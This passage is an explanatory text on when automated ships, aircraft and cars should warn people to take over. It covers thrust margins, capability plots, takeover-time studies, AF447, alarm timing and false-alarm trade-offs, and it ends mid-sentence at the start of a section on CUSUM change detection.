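1. From the thrust and the ship's mass, the program predicts how the ship should move if nothing else were pushing it.
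2. It compares this prediction with the measured movement.
3. It calculates what extra force would explain the difference, and moves its estimate part of the way towards that force.
4. It includes the new estimate in the next prediction, and repeats the cycle many times a minute.

If the invented ship's thrusters push upwind with 100 kN and no other force acts, the ship should accelerate upwind at 0.02 m/s². If it stays still, something must be pushing it downwind with 100 kN. If it accelerates downwind at 0.002 m/s², that force must be 110 kN. Because position measurements are noisy, the program moves its estimate only part of the way toward the newly calculated force at each step. Larger steps make the estimate respond faster, but also make it follow every wave.

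In *Adaptive Control for Marine Vessels Against Harsh Environmental Variation*, Tu, Ge and colleagues (2019) used an observer to raise an alarm in a simulation of an accommodation vessel connected by a gangway to a much larger oil production ship. The larger ship shelters the smaller one from the waves, but when their motion takes the smaller one out of that shelter, the wave force on it rises steeply.

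The observer in this simulation modelled wind but not waves. It received the wind speed of 16 m/s and adjusted three drag coefficients (numbers that convert wind speed into force) until the predicted motion matched the measured motion. For the first 150 seconds, the estimates stayed close to the true values of 0.10 to 0.14. Then the wave force began to build up. Because the observer had no wave term, the extra force quickly raised its drag estimates. The alarm was set to trigger when the average estimate over the last five seconds exceeded 0.2, which happened at 160.17 seconds.

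The vessel's position errors stayed within their limits of 0.3 m in each direction throughout, and the thrust also stayed within its limits. Watching for a breach of the position limits would have given no warning. The ten-second delay came partly from the gradual growth of the wave force and partly from the five-second average.

The alarm switched on a neural network that learned to compensate for the waves, rather than calling a person. It measured a change in the load, not how much thrust was left, so a designer would have to compare the estimated force with the control authority to get a warning of saturation. The result comes from one simulated run of a laboratory model ship whose thrusters give at most 0.7 newtons each. This shows that the method works, but the ten seconds can't be carried over to a full-sized ship, and one run can't give a rate of false alarms.

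An observer of this kind can't be used to identify the cause of a force that its model leaves out. If a damaged propeller delivers less thrust than ordered, the effect on the estimate is the same as that of more wind. The ordered thrust is an especially bad input after saturation because of integrator windup. With the invented ship 20 m off position, an observer that used the ordered thrust would overestimate the wind force by about 600 kN.

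Aircraft designers have tried the same approach for ice. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) proposed treating the whole aircraft as an ice sensor, because ice thickness is a poor guide to its effect on flight. Their simulated autopilot held altitude through the most severe icing they tried, while the airspeed fell and the wing's angle to the airflow rose. The proposed system would estimate how far ice had changed the aircraft's behaviour and adjust its flight limits. This would account for the change in stall speed that caught out the Comair crew.

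The team tested part of this in 2001 on a Twin Otter, a small twin-engine aircraft. The pilots moved the elevator briefly, and the researchers used the aircraft's response to calculate how much lift the wing gained per degree of angle of attack. This figure fell as ice built up and returned roughly to normal when the crew removed the ice. Some of the drops were larger than the ice should have caused, and these coincided with turbulence. In simulation, the researchers also found that long, slow waves in the atmosphere, 8 to 24 km from crest to crest, can reduce an aircraft's performance much as ice does.

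Pilots seldom look for these signs. Of 386 airline pilots who answered the team's survey, 93 percent relied mainly on looking for ice, and only a few mentioned a loss of airspeed or unusual trimming by the autopilot. The team sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so the answers may not represent pilots in general, but they fit what happened on the Comair flight.

### Forecasting the time to saturation

Someone who has to stop a job in time most needs to know how many minutes are left before saturation. The simplest forecast divides the remaining margin by the rate at which it is shrinking. At minute five, the invented ship has 87.5 kN in reserve and its thrust has risen by 14.5 kN in the past minute, so the forecast is six minutes, but saturation is actually five minutes away. At minute two, the forecast is eleven minutes when only eight remain. The forecast is always too optimistic in this example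 because the load rises faster and faster.

Extrapolating the wind speed and then converting it to force is better. This gives the exact answer for the invented ship, but only because the wind in that example rises at a constant rate.

Forecasts from a trend are also sensitive to noise. If a gust raised the last thrust reading, at minute five, by 5 kN, or 2.5 percent of the ship's total, the forecast would drop from six minutes to about four. A lull that lowered the reading by the same amount would raise the forecast to nearly ten minutes. Averaging over a longer period steadies the forecast but makes it slower to react when the weather changes.

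For work that takes a long time to stop, IMO calls for consequence analysis to include a simulation of the thrust and power that would remain after the worst-case failure. According to IMCA, the operator has to enter the expected weather trend by hand, so the result depends on someone having checked the forecast. Thrust trends give no warning of a squall, because thruster loads show no sign of it before it hits. The Marine Technology Society advises operators to watch for squall lines on radar and to start more generators or change heading before one arrives.

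### Weather limits and capability plots

A crew can also set a limit on the weather itself, using a *capability plot* that shows what weather the ship can withstand from every direction. For each wind angle, a program raises the wind speed until the thrust needed equals the thrust available, then marks that speed on a circular chart. The marks form a closed curve around the ship.

The hypothetical ship, side-on to the wind, reaches its limit at 20 m/s with all its thrusters and at 14.1 m/s with half of them. When the ship points into the wind, the force at a given wind speed is a quarter as large and the limits rise to 40 and 28 m/s, which makes the curve long and narrow.

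The Marine Technology Society recommends separate plots for the intact ship, for the loss of its most effective thruster and for its worst-case failure, each at several current speeds. The plots have to be redrawn when a new crane or cabin block changes how the wind acts on the ship.

Many plots balance only steady forces. An example in Oilfield Technology's *Stopping time* reserves 15 percent of the thrust for changing forces, which would lower the invented ship's side-on limit from 20 to 18.4 m/s. An alternative in the same article checks whether the ship's motion stays within limits of 5 m and 5 degrees. The plots also depend on assumptions about the sea. A software manual from AVEVA describes a calculation that keeps the current fixed and sets wave height according to wind speed, a relationship that doesn't hold when swell arrives from a distant storm. DNV's *DP capability standard clarity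 consistency comparability* says that reports from different designers used to be of limited use for comparing ships because their input data differed.

Crews can check a capability plot against the real ship by recording the ship's position at regular intervals, such as every 30 seconds, in known weather and with a known set of thrusters. The resulting *footprint plot* shows how well the ship holds position and whether it fails to do so at a lower wind speed than calculated. Crews using a capability plot should not rely on the catch-all "current" on the positioning display.

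A faulty wind sensor makes a weather limit unreliable. If the sensor reads too high, it can cause a false alarm. Some positioning systems will also thrust against the nonexistent wind and push the ship out of position, which may be the more serious problem.

Applied to the invented ship, the limits from the example table and the capability plot give these times:

| Signal | Limit | Time reached (min:s) |
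|---|---|---|
| Thrust in use, reassess | 45% | 3:25 |
| Wind speed, from the worst-case capability plot | 14 m/s | 4:00 |
| Thrust in use, halt work | 50% | 4:08 |
| Consequence analysis with a three-minute timer | 50% | 7:08 |
| Saturation | 100% | 10:00 |
| Deviation, warning | 3 m | 11:05 |
| Deviation, halt work | 5 m | 11:17 |

The thrust and wind limits are reached so early largely because they allow for the loss of half the thrusters. At minute four, nothing has failed and the ship could hold position for another six minutes, so a crew whose equipment never fails would come to see these warnings as false. Weather limits are the only signals in the table that a crew can compare with tomorrow's forecast before starting the job. For autonomous ships, these limits are also part of the operational envelope.

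### The effort spent on staying safe

Some controllers compute another measure of difficulty as a by-product. *Model predictive control* recalculates a short plan many times a second. Among the plans that meet a set of constraints, such as keeping clear of obstacles, it looks for the one with the lowest total penalty for lost speed and hard steering. The calculation also produces a *multiplier* for each constraint, which measures how much the penalty would fall if that constraint were slightly looser. A large multiplier means that the controller is sacrificing a lot of speed or smooth steering to stay safe.

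Suppose a car's controller would normally accelerate at 1 m/s², but must brake at 2 m/s² or harder to stay clear of an obstacle. In the simplest version of the problem, the multiplier is the difference between +1 and −2, which is 3. If the car were slower at the same distance and could safely accelerate at 1.5 m/s², the multiplier would be zero. The multiplier therefore depends on how hard it is to avoid the obstacle, which distance alone doesn't show.

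*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these multipliers can warn of a collision, using a simulated one-tenth-scale car driving through crossing traffic with six other cars. The controller planned 1.1 seconds ahead and updated its plan every 50 milliseconds. Its internal model left out tyre slip, steering delay and motor limits, all of which the simulation included. The stress signal was a weighted sum of the multipliers for all the other cars over the whole plan, minus its usual level at the start of the run. The controller already computes the multipliers, so the signal needs no extra optimisation.

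The team compared it with fifteen geometric detectors, which used predicted clearance, its rate of change, the time to collision and the braking required. The geometric alarm sounded if any of the fifteen did. The team set all the thresholds on 500 training scenarios, allowing each method false alarms in at most 10 percent of harmless scenarios. They then ran 2,000 new scenarios with the thresholds unchanged and the hypotheses and pass mark fixed in advance.

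The car collided in 316 of the 2,000 scenarios. In 309 of these, braking after the first moment could still have prevented the collision. An alarm counted as in time if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking would work.

| Alarm in time | Collisions (of 309) |
|---|---|
| Stress signal only | 85 |
| Geometric detectors only | 18 |
| Both | 128 |
| Neither | 78 |

The stress signal gave timely warning of 213 collisions (69 percent), and the geometric detectors of 146 (47 percent). Together, the two methods gave timely warning of 231, though the team did not tune the combination to the same false-alarm budget. In the remaining 78 collisions, an alarm sounded, but typically 0.05 seconds too late.

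They then re-ran the 85 cases that only the stress signal had caught, and applied full brakes from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them, so the alarms came early enough to be useful. But the study had no control arm in which the car braked just as hard at moments without an alarm, and that might also have prevented many of these collisions. The team did not examine the three failures individually.

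The best evidence for what the signal measures comes from six pairs of scripted scenes in which another car cut in. Within each pair, that car moved the same way relative to the simulated car, and only the neighbouring lane differed. In all six pairs, the stress stayed at zero when the lane was open, but when a third car blocked it, the stress rose to about 14 and the alarm sounded. The signal was therefore responding to the loss of the escape route.

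The advantage remained after changes to the car. The team repeated the test under eleven altered conditions without resetting any threshold. In the original test, the stress signal alone had caught 27.5 percent of the avoidable collisions. That share stayed between 23.4 and 27.5 percent when the team changed friction, mass, or motor and brake strength. Bad sensor data lowered it more, to 17 percent when the team combined a 100-millisecond delay with noise and missing readings.

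The stress alarm is weak against fast threats. When a hidden car crossed an intersection at 1.5 m/s, the alarm sounded 0.9 seconds before the conflict. Above about 2 m/s it did not sound, while the geometric detectors still gave about four seconds of warning. The stress signal needs roughly a second of observation to build up. It can also go stale in an emergency, because a controller that finds no plan meeting the constraints produces no new multipliers, and the monitor keeps the last value.

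Chahine and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulated traffic, where the other cars held a constant speed and never reacted. They did not test wind, waves or ice. The stress signal outperformed the geometric detectors only when the required warning time was under about half a second, which is long enough to trigger automatic brakes but far too short to hand control to a person.

For a ship in a rising wind, the multiplier might well react later than the plain thrust reading. A multiplier stays at zero until its constraint affects the plan, and a controller that plans only 1.1 seconds ahead won't account for a thrust limit that is ten minutes away. A ship that planned an hour ahead from a wind forecast could in principle get a much earlier signal. That signal would depend on the forecast, and the ship would need a controller that solves this kind of planning problem, which a simple autopilot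 does not.

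## How long does a person need to take over?

Drivers of automated cars in simulators usually steer or brake within about three seconds of an alarm. Ships' masters say they need about three minutes to reach the bridge in an emergency and understand the situation. Both figures are averages, and some people in each group need several times as long. On the invented ship in the rising wind, the thrust reading gives its first warning six and a half minutes before saturation, which would be enough time for most masters but not all.

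### From the alarm to adequate control

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides a takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. The operator on the supply ship must therefore notice the alarm, understand that the wind is using up the thrust, decide whether to stop the pump or turn the ship, and then do it.

These stages overlap. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, describe a driver's hands, eyes and thoughts as getting ready in parallel, so the slowest of them determines how long the takeover takes. For example, a driver who is eating may decide to brake before putting down the food.

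Most car studies measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way, even if the driver swerves in the wrong direction. The supply ship operator's time runs until his first useful action, so figures from car studies are best read as a minimum.

People take a fairly constant time to get their hands and feet into place. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites two experiments in which this time did not change significantly between traffic situations. Most of the variation in takeover time therefore seems to come from understanding the situation and deciding what to do, which are harder to observe. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that having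 hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover.

A driver who reacts quickly can still be slow to regain stable control. In a simulated emergency in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers with less warning reacted sooner but handled the car more roughly, and the whole takeover, including the time needed to steady the car, took longer.

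Liang and colleagues compared drivers' reaction times in ten driving experiments with the warning times those experiments recommended. On average, drivers made their first deliberate input after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning time left them another 6 seconds. An alarm timed only to the first input would leave no time for the manoeuvre.

### Drivers

In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a simulator and reads, plays a game or makes a phone call while the car drives itself. An obstacle, such as two crashed vehicles, blocks the lane ahead, and an alarm sounds a set time, most commonly seven seconds, before the car would hit it.

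*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People who had to brake when they saw a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

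Averages also hide large differences between people in the same situation. Liang and colleagues list standard deviations, a measure of that spread, for several simulator experiments:

| Drivers and situation | Average (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Young, on the phone, heavy traffic | 3.66 | 1.24 |
| Young, reading, low urgency | 3.61 | 1.79 |
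| Older, reading, low urgency | 4.33 | 1.84 |

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to take-over time, while looking at something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. Resting with closed eyes added 1.19 seconds in the few studies that tested it. Age had no consistent effect.

People also take over more slowly when they have more warning. McDonald and colleagues fitted a line through results with 3 to 30 seconds of warning and found that each extra second added 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. An earlier analysis by Gold and colleagues put the figure at 0.33 seconds for warnings between 5 and 7.8 seconds. Drivers who were already steering by hand when an emergency arose showed a similar effect, taking 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer for each extra second available.

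Extra warning is still worth having. If each additional second of warning delays the first input by 0.3 seconds, going from 5 to 10 seconds of warning delays it by 1.5 seconds and leaves 3.5 seconds more for everything after it. Drivers with short warnings brake and steer harder and crash more often, so part of the delay is probably useful time spent looking around. The effect also seems to level off. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, the average time rose from 2.07 seconds with 3 seconds of warning to 3.47 with 11, then fell to 3.08 with 15.

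Takeover times vary widely when there is no time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watch the automation, and asked them to resume control when it suited them. The quickest took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers took longer when they were reading, and their times varied more.

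Takeovers on real roads can look much faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so the average is little help in estimating how long someone who is reading would need.

### People in charge of ships

Ship studies are fewer and smaller. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports that early experiments on highly automated inland vessels by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. That is over twice the 10 seconds that Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggested for an operator already overseeing the ship, though the two figures may not describe equally attentive people.

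In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 gamers and trained navigators supervise simulated ships from a control room. After 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring, each participant dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and in the second the participant had to spot the problem. Participants had 20 or 60 seconds to act.

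Participants performed worse when they had only 20 seconds to take over, when they were watching three ships instead of one, and when they had no decision support system. The longer monitoring period, half an hour, affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. A night watch is much longer, so this is weak evidence that performance would hold up on real shifts. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

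The best available figures for a person who isn't at the controls come from mariners' memories. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They treated the ship as autonomous from the master's point of view because it had been running without him until the call.

The masters estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for routine calls, and the longest were 10 and 30 minutes respectively. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

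For their most stressful call to the bridge, the masters reported having an average of 8.1 minutes available and using 3.1. For their most recent call, which was often less serious, they had 10.3 minutes and used 3.2. They seem to hurry to the bridge whatever the reason and find out how urgent the call is when they get there.

Most of the masters had a colleague waiting to explain the problem. Of 37 who described their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover was effective and 18 said the bridge alarms were. A person called to take over an unattended ship would have only the alarms and displays, and unless designers made these clearer, would probably take longer to understand the situation.

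People don't reliably remember how fast they acted, and the 47 volunteers may not represent the profession. Still, the longest time they gave for an emergency matches the 10 minutes that Fjørtoft and Rødseth allowed for an operator who might be asleep.

### The slow tail

Takeover times are skewed because they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. A few very slow responses therefore pull the average above the *median*, the time by which half the people have responded. Zhang and colleagues found that averages exceeded medians by about 12 percent in the studies that reported both.

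The 12 percent gap between the mean and the median can be used to estimate roughly how long the slowest people take. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, the 95th percentile (the time by which 95 of 100 people have responded) is about 2.2 times the median. An experiment with a mean of 2.72 seconds would then have a median of 2.4 seconds, and one driver in twenty would need more than 5 seconds.

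Suppose that standby officers on a fleet of ships have a median takeover time of 3 minutes and a 95th percentile of 8 minutes. On the same assumption about the distribution, their average is 3.6 minutes. The share of takeovers that come too late depends on the lead time:

| Lead time (minutes) | Takeovers that come too late |
|---|---|
| 3 (the median) | 50% |
| 3.6 (the average) | 38% |
| 5 | 20% |
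| 8 (the 95th percentile) | 5% |
| 12 | 1% |
| 19 | 0.1% |

If designers set the lead time to the average officer's takeover time, more than a third of ships would have a late takeover. Setting it to the 95th percentile would still leave one takeover in twenty late, or about one every four years on a ship with five such alarms a year. Reducing that rate to one in a thousand would take 11 more minutes of lead time.

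A lower median doesn't necessarily mean fewer late takeovers. If a second group of officers had a median of 2 minutes but a 95th percentile of 12, they would look faster in most drills. But with 8 minutes of lead time, about 10 percent of their takeovers would come too late, twice the share in the first group.

Experiments also measure the slowest takeovers least accurately. Many takeover studies have about 20 participants, and by chance more than a third of samples that size would include nobody from the slowest 5 percent of the population. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that average times are a poor guide to collisions because the drivers who crash are outliers.

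Some researchers therefore report how long most people need. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* describes a simulator study by German insurers with 60 drivers aged 20 to 76. It gives the time by which 90 percent of them had looked back at the road, so the slowest 10 percent would need longer.

Conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to widen the spread. Zhang and colleagues found that the average correlated strongly with the standard deviation (r = 0.82). If bad weather doubled all the standby officers' times, the median would rise by 3 minutes and the 95th percentile by 8.

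### Taking over in bad weather

The most closely studied failure of this kind is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. It was cruising at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left two co-pilots in charge while he rested. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the flight in its final report (2012).

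Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. One of the co-pilots announced almost at once that he had the controls. As car studies measure it, the takeover was complete within a few seconds.

The aircraft was still flying normally at that point, and would have continued to if the pilots had kept its nose and engine power roughly where they were. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled within a minute of the handover. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot lowered the nose and kept it down.

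The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone aboard.

Ice had disabled this aircraft's sensors, but unlike the Comair aircraft, it had not run short of control authority. The pilot's inputs then used up the margin, so a poor first action after the alarm shortened the lead time.

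The accident shows several ways bad weather can make a takeover slower or worse. One is *startle*, an involuntary reaction to something sudden that briefly disrupts thinking. The BEA believed it played a major part in the first moments. Startle is more likely when the autopilot handles the conditions without any warning until it disconnects, because the pilot has had no reason to expect trouble.

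Losing the feel of the vehicle can also slow a takeover. When the autopilot disconnected, the A330's flight controls also switched to a mode that changed how the aircraft responded in roll, and the pilot spent the first half-minute struggling to keep the wings level. In the van den Eijkel experiment on icing, holding the control column helped pilots notice the problem. On a ship, a person who takes over late must also deal with the vessel's existing motion. The invented ship is already drifting at half a metre per second when it is 20 m off position.

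Poor sensors and noise make it harder to understand what is happening. The weather that ends automatic control may also corrupt the readings a person needs, as it did on the supply ship whose computer rejected all four of its position sensors. Air France 447's speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, but the aircraft had stalled by the time they were correct again. The crew also had to pick out the important signals among a stream of warnings and the sound of the airflow.

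A lack of recent practice affects both the decision and the action. The two co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Zhang and colleagues found that in driving experiments, people's second takeover was one second faster than their first. Averages from experiments with repeated takeovers may therefore underestimate how long an operator needs for their first real takeover in years.

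Martinsen (2013) interviewed 13 experienced operators about 24 incidents for *Characteristics of Critical Incidents in Dynamic Positioning* and identified experience as one of four recurring themes. The thesis draws on research by Gary Klein and colleagues with fire commanders, who made 80 percent of their decisions in under a minute. The commanders recognised a familiar type of situation and recalled what usually worked. An operator who has rarely handled a force-off has fewer memories to draw on and may have to work out what to do, which takes longer.

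People may take over faster when they can see bad weather coming. In a handful of driving studies, participants who could anticipate the alarm, such as from the traffic or the weather, were about half a second faster. In its investigation of Air France 447, the BEA also looked at 13 earlier cases in which aircraft of the same family lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and those crews kept control. The accident shows how badly a handover can go, but it can't show how often this happens.

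### One supervisor, many machines

All these times are for a person who is free when the alarm sounds. Veitch and colleagues' participants performed worse with three ships than with one, and Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

On an ordinary day, a supervisor looking after six ships would rarely have two calling for help at once. Suppose each ship calls once a day at a random time, and the supervisor takes three minutes to understand the problem and leave the ship in a safe state. The chance that another ship calls during those three minutes is about 1 percent.

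If a storm reaches six ships within the same minute, each has a lead time of ten minutes, and one supervisor needs 3 minutes per ship, the supervisor can handle only three in time. The other three would be finished at minutes 12, 15 and 18, which is too late. A second supervisor would be enough to handle all six in time, but would have almost nothing to do for the rest of the year. This calculation leaves out the time needed to decide which ship to help first.

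A queue of this kind formed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm their decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. So many requests arrived at once that they caused a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

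Waymo's remote staff only had to answer a question, which is a much smaller job than taking control of a ship in a gale. The cars could also wait where they were without drifting into anything. But stopping is harmless only if few machines do it at the same time. Wu and colleagues note that many self-driving cars taking safety measures at once can cause jams or accidents, although a single car doing so hardly affects traffic.

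## When should the alarm sound?

An alarm comes in time if the system detects the problem early enough for a person to take over and for their action to take effect. On the hypothetical ship in the rising wind, the alarm has to sound while the thrusters still have about 40 percent of their force in reserve. An alarm that early will often prove unnecessary, and people tend to ignore alarms that are usually unnecessary.

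### The timing condition

The three delays follow one another, so they add up:

detection delay + takeover time + action time < time available

The time available runs from the first measurement that shows the problem to the deadline for completing the action. The point of no return is that deadline minus the time the action takes. The condition therefore also means that the detection delay plus the takeover time must be shorter than the time left before the point of no return.

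Suppose the crew's only remedy is to turn the bow into the wind, which cuts the wind force to a quarter. The turn takes three minutes, and they must finish it before the thrusters saturate at ten minutes. The point of no return is therefore at seven minutes, when the wind is 17 m/s and the thrusters are at 72 percent. After that, it is too late to begin the turn, even though the ship will hold its position until the ten-minute mark and still has more than a quarter of its thrust unused at seven minutes.

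This deadline is a simplification. The wind force falls as the bow comes round, which would help a crew that started slightly late, but turning also uses thrust.

With no detection delay, the possible alarm limits compare as follows:

| Alarm limit | Sounds at (min:s) | Time to saturation | Time left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% thrust | 4:08 | 351 s | 171 s |
| 60% thrust | 5:30 | 270 s | 90 s |
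| 70% thrust | 6:44 | 196 s | 16 s |
| 80% thrust | 7:53 | 127 s | none (53 s too late) |
| 3 m off position | 11:05 | none (65 s after) | none (245 s too late) |

Even an instant response to an alarm at 80 percent of available thrust would come too late. An alarm on position error sounds later still, after the thrusters have saturated.

Whether 90 seconds is enough depends on who has to respond. It would probably be enough for an operator at the console. The masters in Wróbel and colleagues' survey needed about three minutes on average in an emergency, so an alarm for them would have to sound at four minutes, when the thrusters are at 49 percent. The hypothetical standby officers' 95th percentile is eight minutes, so an alarm that covers it would have to sound a minute before the example begins, when the wind is 9 m/s and the thrusters are at 20 percent.

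### The recoverable set

The same reasoning applies to any machine if the designer thinks in terms of states. A *state* lists everything that affects what can happen next. For the ship, this includes its position, speed and heading, the wind, how fast the wind is rising, and which thrusters work. The *recoverable set* contains every state from which at least one available action, started immediately, still avoids the harm. The point of no return is the moment the ship leaves this set.

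An alarm at the edge of the set leaves the person no time, because the state keeps changing while they respond. The alarm must sound while the ship is far enough inside the set to still be there after the detection delay and a slow takeover. The faster the state is moving towards the edge, the larger this margin must be. The next table gives, for three rates of wind increase, the last moment to start the turn and the alarm limit that leaves the person 90 seconds.

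| Wind rises per minute | Last moment to start the turn | Alarm needed for 90 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 18.5 m/s (86% thrust) | 17.75 m/s (79% thrust) |
| 1 m/s | 17 m/s (72%) | 15.5 m/s (60%) |
| 2 m/s | 14 m/s (49%) | 11 m/s (30%) |

An alarm set at a fixed limit of 60 percent would therefore sound unnecessarily early in the slow wind and too late in the fast one, where it would leave only 135 seconds for a turn that takes 180. An alarm based on the predicted time to saturation would adjust to the wind, but errors in the forecast would cause errors in its timing.

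Equipment failures shrink the set too. With a quarter of its thrust lost, the ship saturates almost three minutes sooner, so the crew would have to start turning by 4:19. An alarm fixed at 120 kilonewtons, 60 percent of the original thrust, would sound more than a minute too late. An alarm set to 60 percent of the thrust still available would sound in time but leave the crew 54 seconds instead of 90.

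### What an early alarm costs

Moving the alarm from 80 to 60 percent gives the crew nearly two and a half more minutes, but it also produces more alarms that lead to nothing, because the wind often rises for a while and then eases.

Suppose that the thrust passes 60 percent on 100 occasions. On 25 of these it also passes 80 percent, and on 10 it reaches saturation if nobody acts. An alarm at 60 percent sounds 100 times, and 10 percent of those alarms are needed. An alarm at 80 percent sounds 25 times for the same 10 emergencies, so 40 percent are needed, but all 10 of the needed alarms sound after the point of no return.

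In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones describes a fundamental trade-off in collision warning systems for cars. Earlier warnings give the driver more time and a better chance of avoiding the hazard, but they are more likely to be unnecessary because a sensor was wrong or the hazard went away.

These two kinds of unneeded warning may affect people differently. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, use "false alarm" only for a random activation that the driver can't make sense of. They call a warning "unnecessary" if the system's algorithm classifies the situation as hazardous but the driver does not. The ship's 90 surplus alarms are of the second kind, because the wind was rising each time. A crew that can see the wind reading can at least understand why the alarm sounded.

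Needed alarms are also hard to count afterwards. If the crew turns the ship every time the alarm sounds, the controller never saturates, and nobody can tell from the logbook which ten of a hundred alarms prevented an accident.

The ship example assumes that one strong rise in ten ends in saturation. Most real hazards are much rarer than that among the situations a detector has to judge. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive detector with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms in cars, because the *base rate* of imminent collisions, meaning how often they occur, is so low.

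For example, a detector might catch 99 percent of emergencies and raise a false alarm in 2 percent of uneventful hours. If one hour in 1,000 contains an emergency, 1,000 hours will produce about one correct alarm and 20 false ones, so fewer than 5 percent of the alarms are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate twentyfold, to 0.1 percent, would still leave about half the alarms false.

### How people treat unreliable alarms

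Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond when many alarms are wrong. They ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. A detector checked each container of product, and when it showed a red light, the participant decided whether to send the container back for reworking. Participants had other work to do at the same time.

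Throughout the study, the detector caught 80 percent of the bad containers and raised a false alarm for 40 percent of the good ones. Only the share of bad containers varied. Increasing it from about 5 to about 82 percent raised the share of correct alarms from 10 to 90 percent.

In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half of the session, those whose alarms were correct 10 percent of the time responded to about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were correct 70 or 90 percent of the time responded to almost all. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them.

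Ignoring those alarms made sense in the experiment because it deducted as many points for missing a bad container as for reworking a good one. On a ship, an accident is much worse than a needless turn. If one alarm in ten is needed, turning the ship every time is worthwhile as long as an accident would be more than ten times as bad as a turn. But a crew that accepts this argument could still become slower to respond after a month of needless turns.

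Slower responses use up the time that an earlier alarm is meant to provide. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39 percent of alarms were correct, but slowly when only 25 percent were. If the same held on the ship, the crew would respond promptly to the alarm at 80 percent, which comes too late, and slowly to the one at 60 percent.

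The second experiment was more encouraging. Another 80 participants could check the underlying data before deciding, and each check took about eight seconds. Most of them checked nearly all the doubtful alarms, and hardly anyone ignored them. In the group where only 10 percent of alarms were correct, participants made the right decision on 98 percent of them. In the third experiment, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds had little effect. Adding another task in the fourth did affect the results, so busy operators may check less carefully.

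Checking took time away from other work. In the groups whose alarms were correct half the time or less, participants who could check completed about 61 orders on their other task, compared with 75 for those who couldn't.

A 14-second check would fit into the ship operator's 90 seconds. But the experiment's check was always correct, while nothing on the ship's console can show for certain at five and a half minutes whether the wind will keep rising. The operator can rule out a faulty sensor and look at the forecast, but this would settle only some cases.

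### How quickly a detector can be sure

The trade-off between speed and false alarms is partly mathematical. In *quickest change detection*, a detector sees readings one at a time. The readings follow one statistical pattern until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards, and the detector should notice the change as soon as possible. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) measures false alarms by the average time between them while nothing has changed.

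The best-known method is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum:

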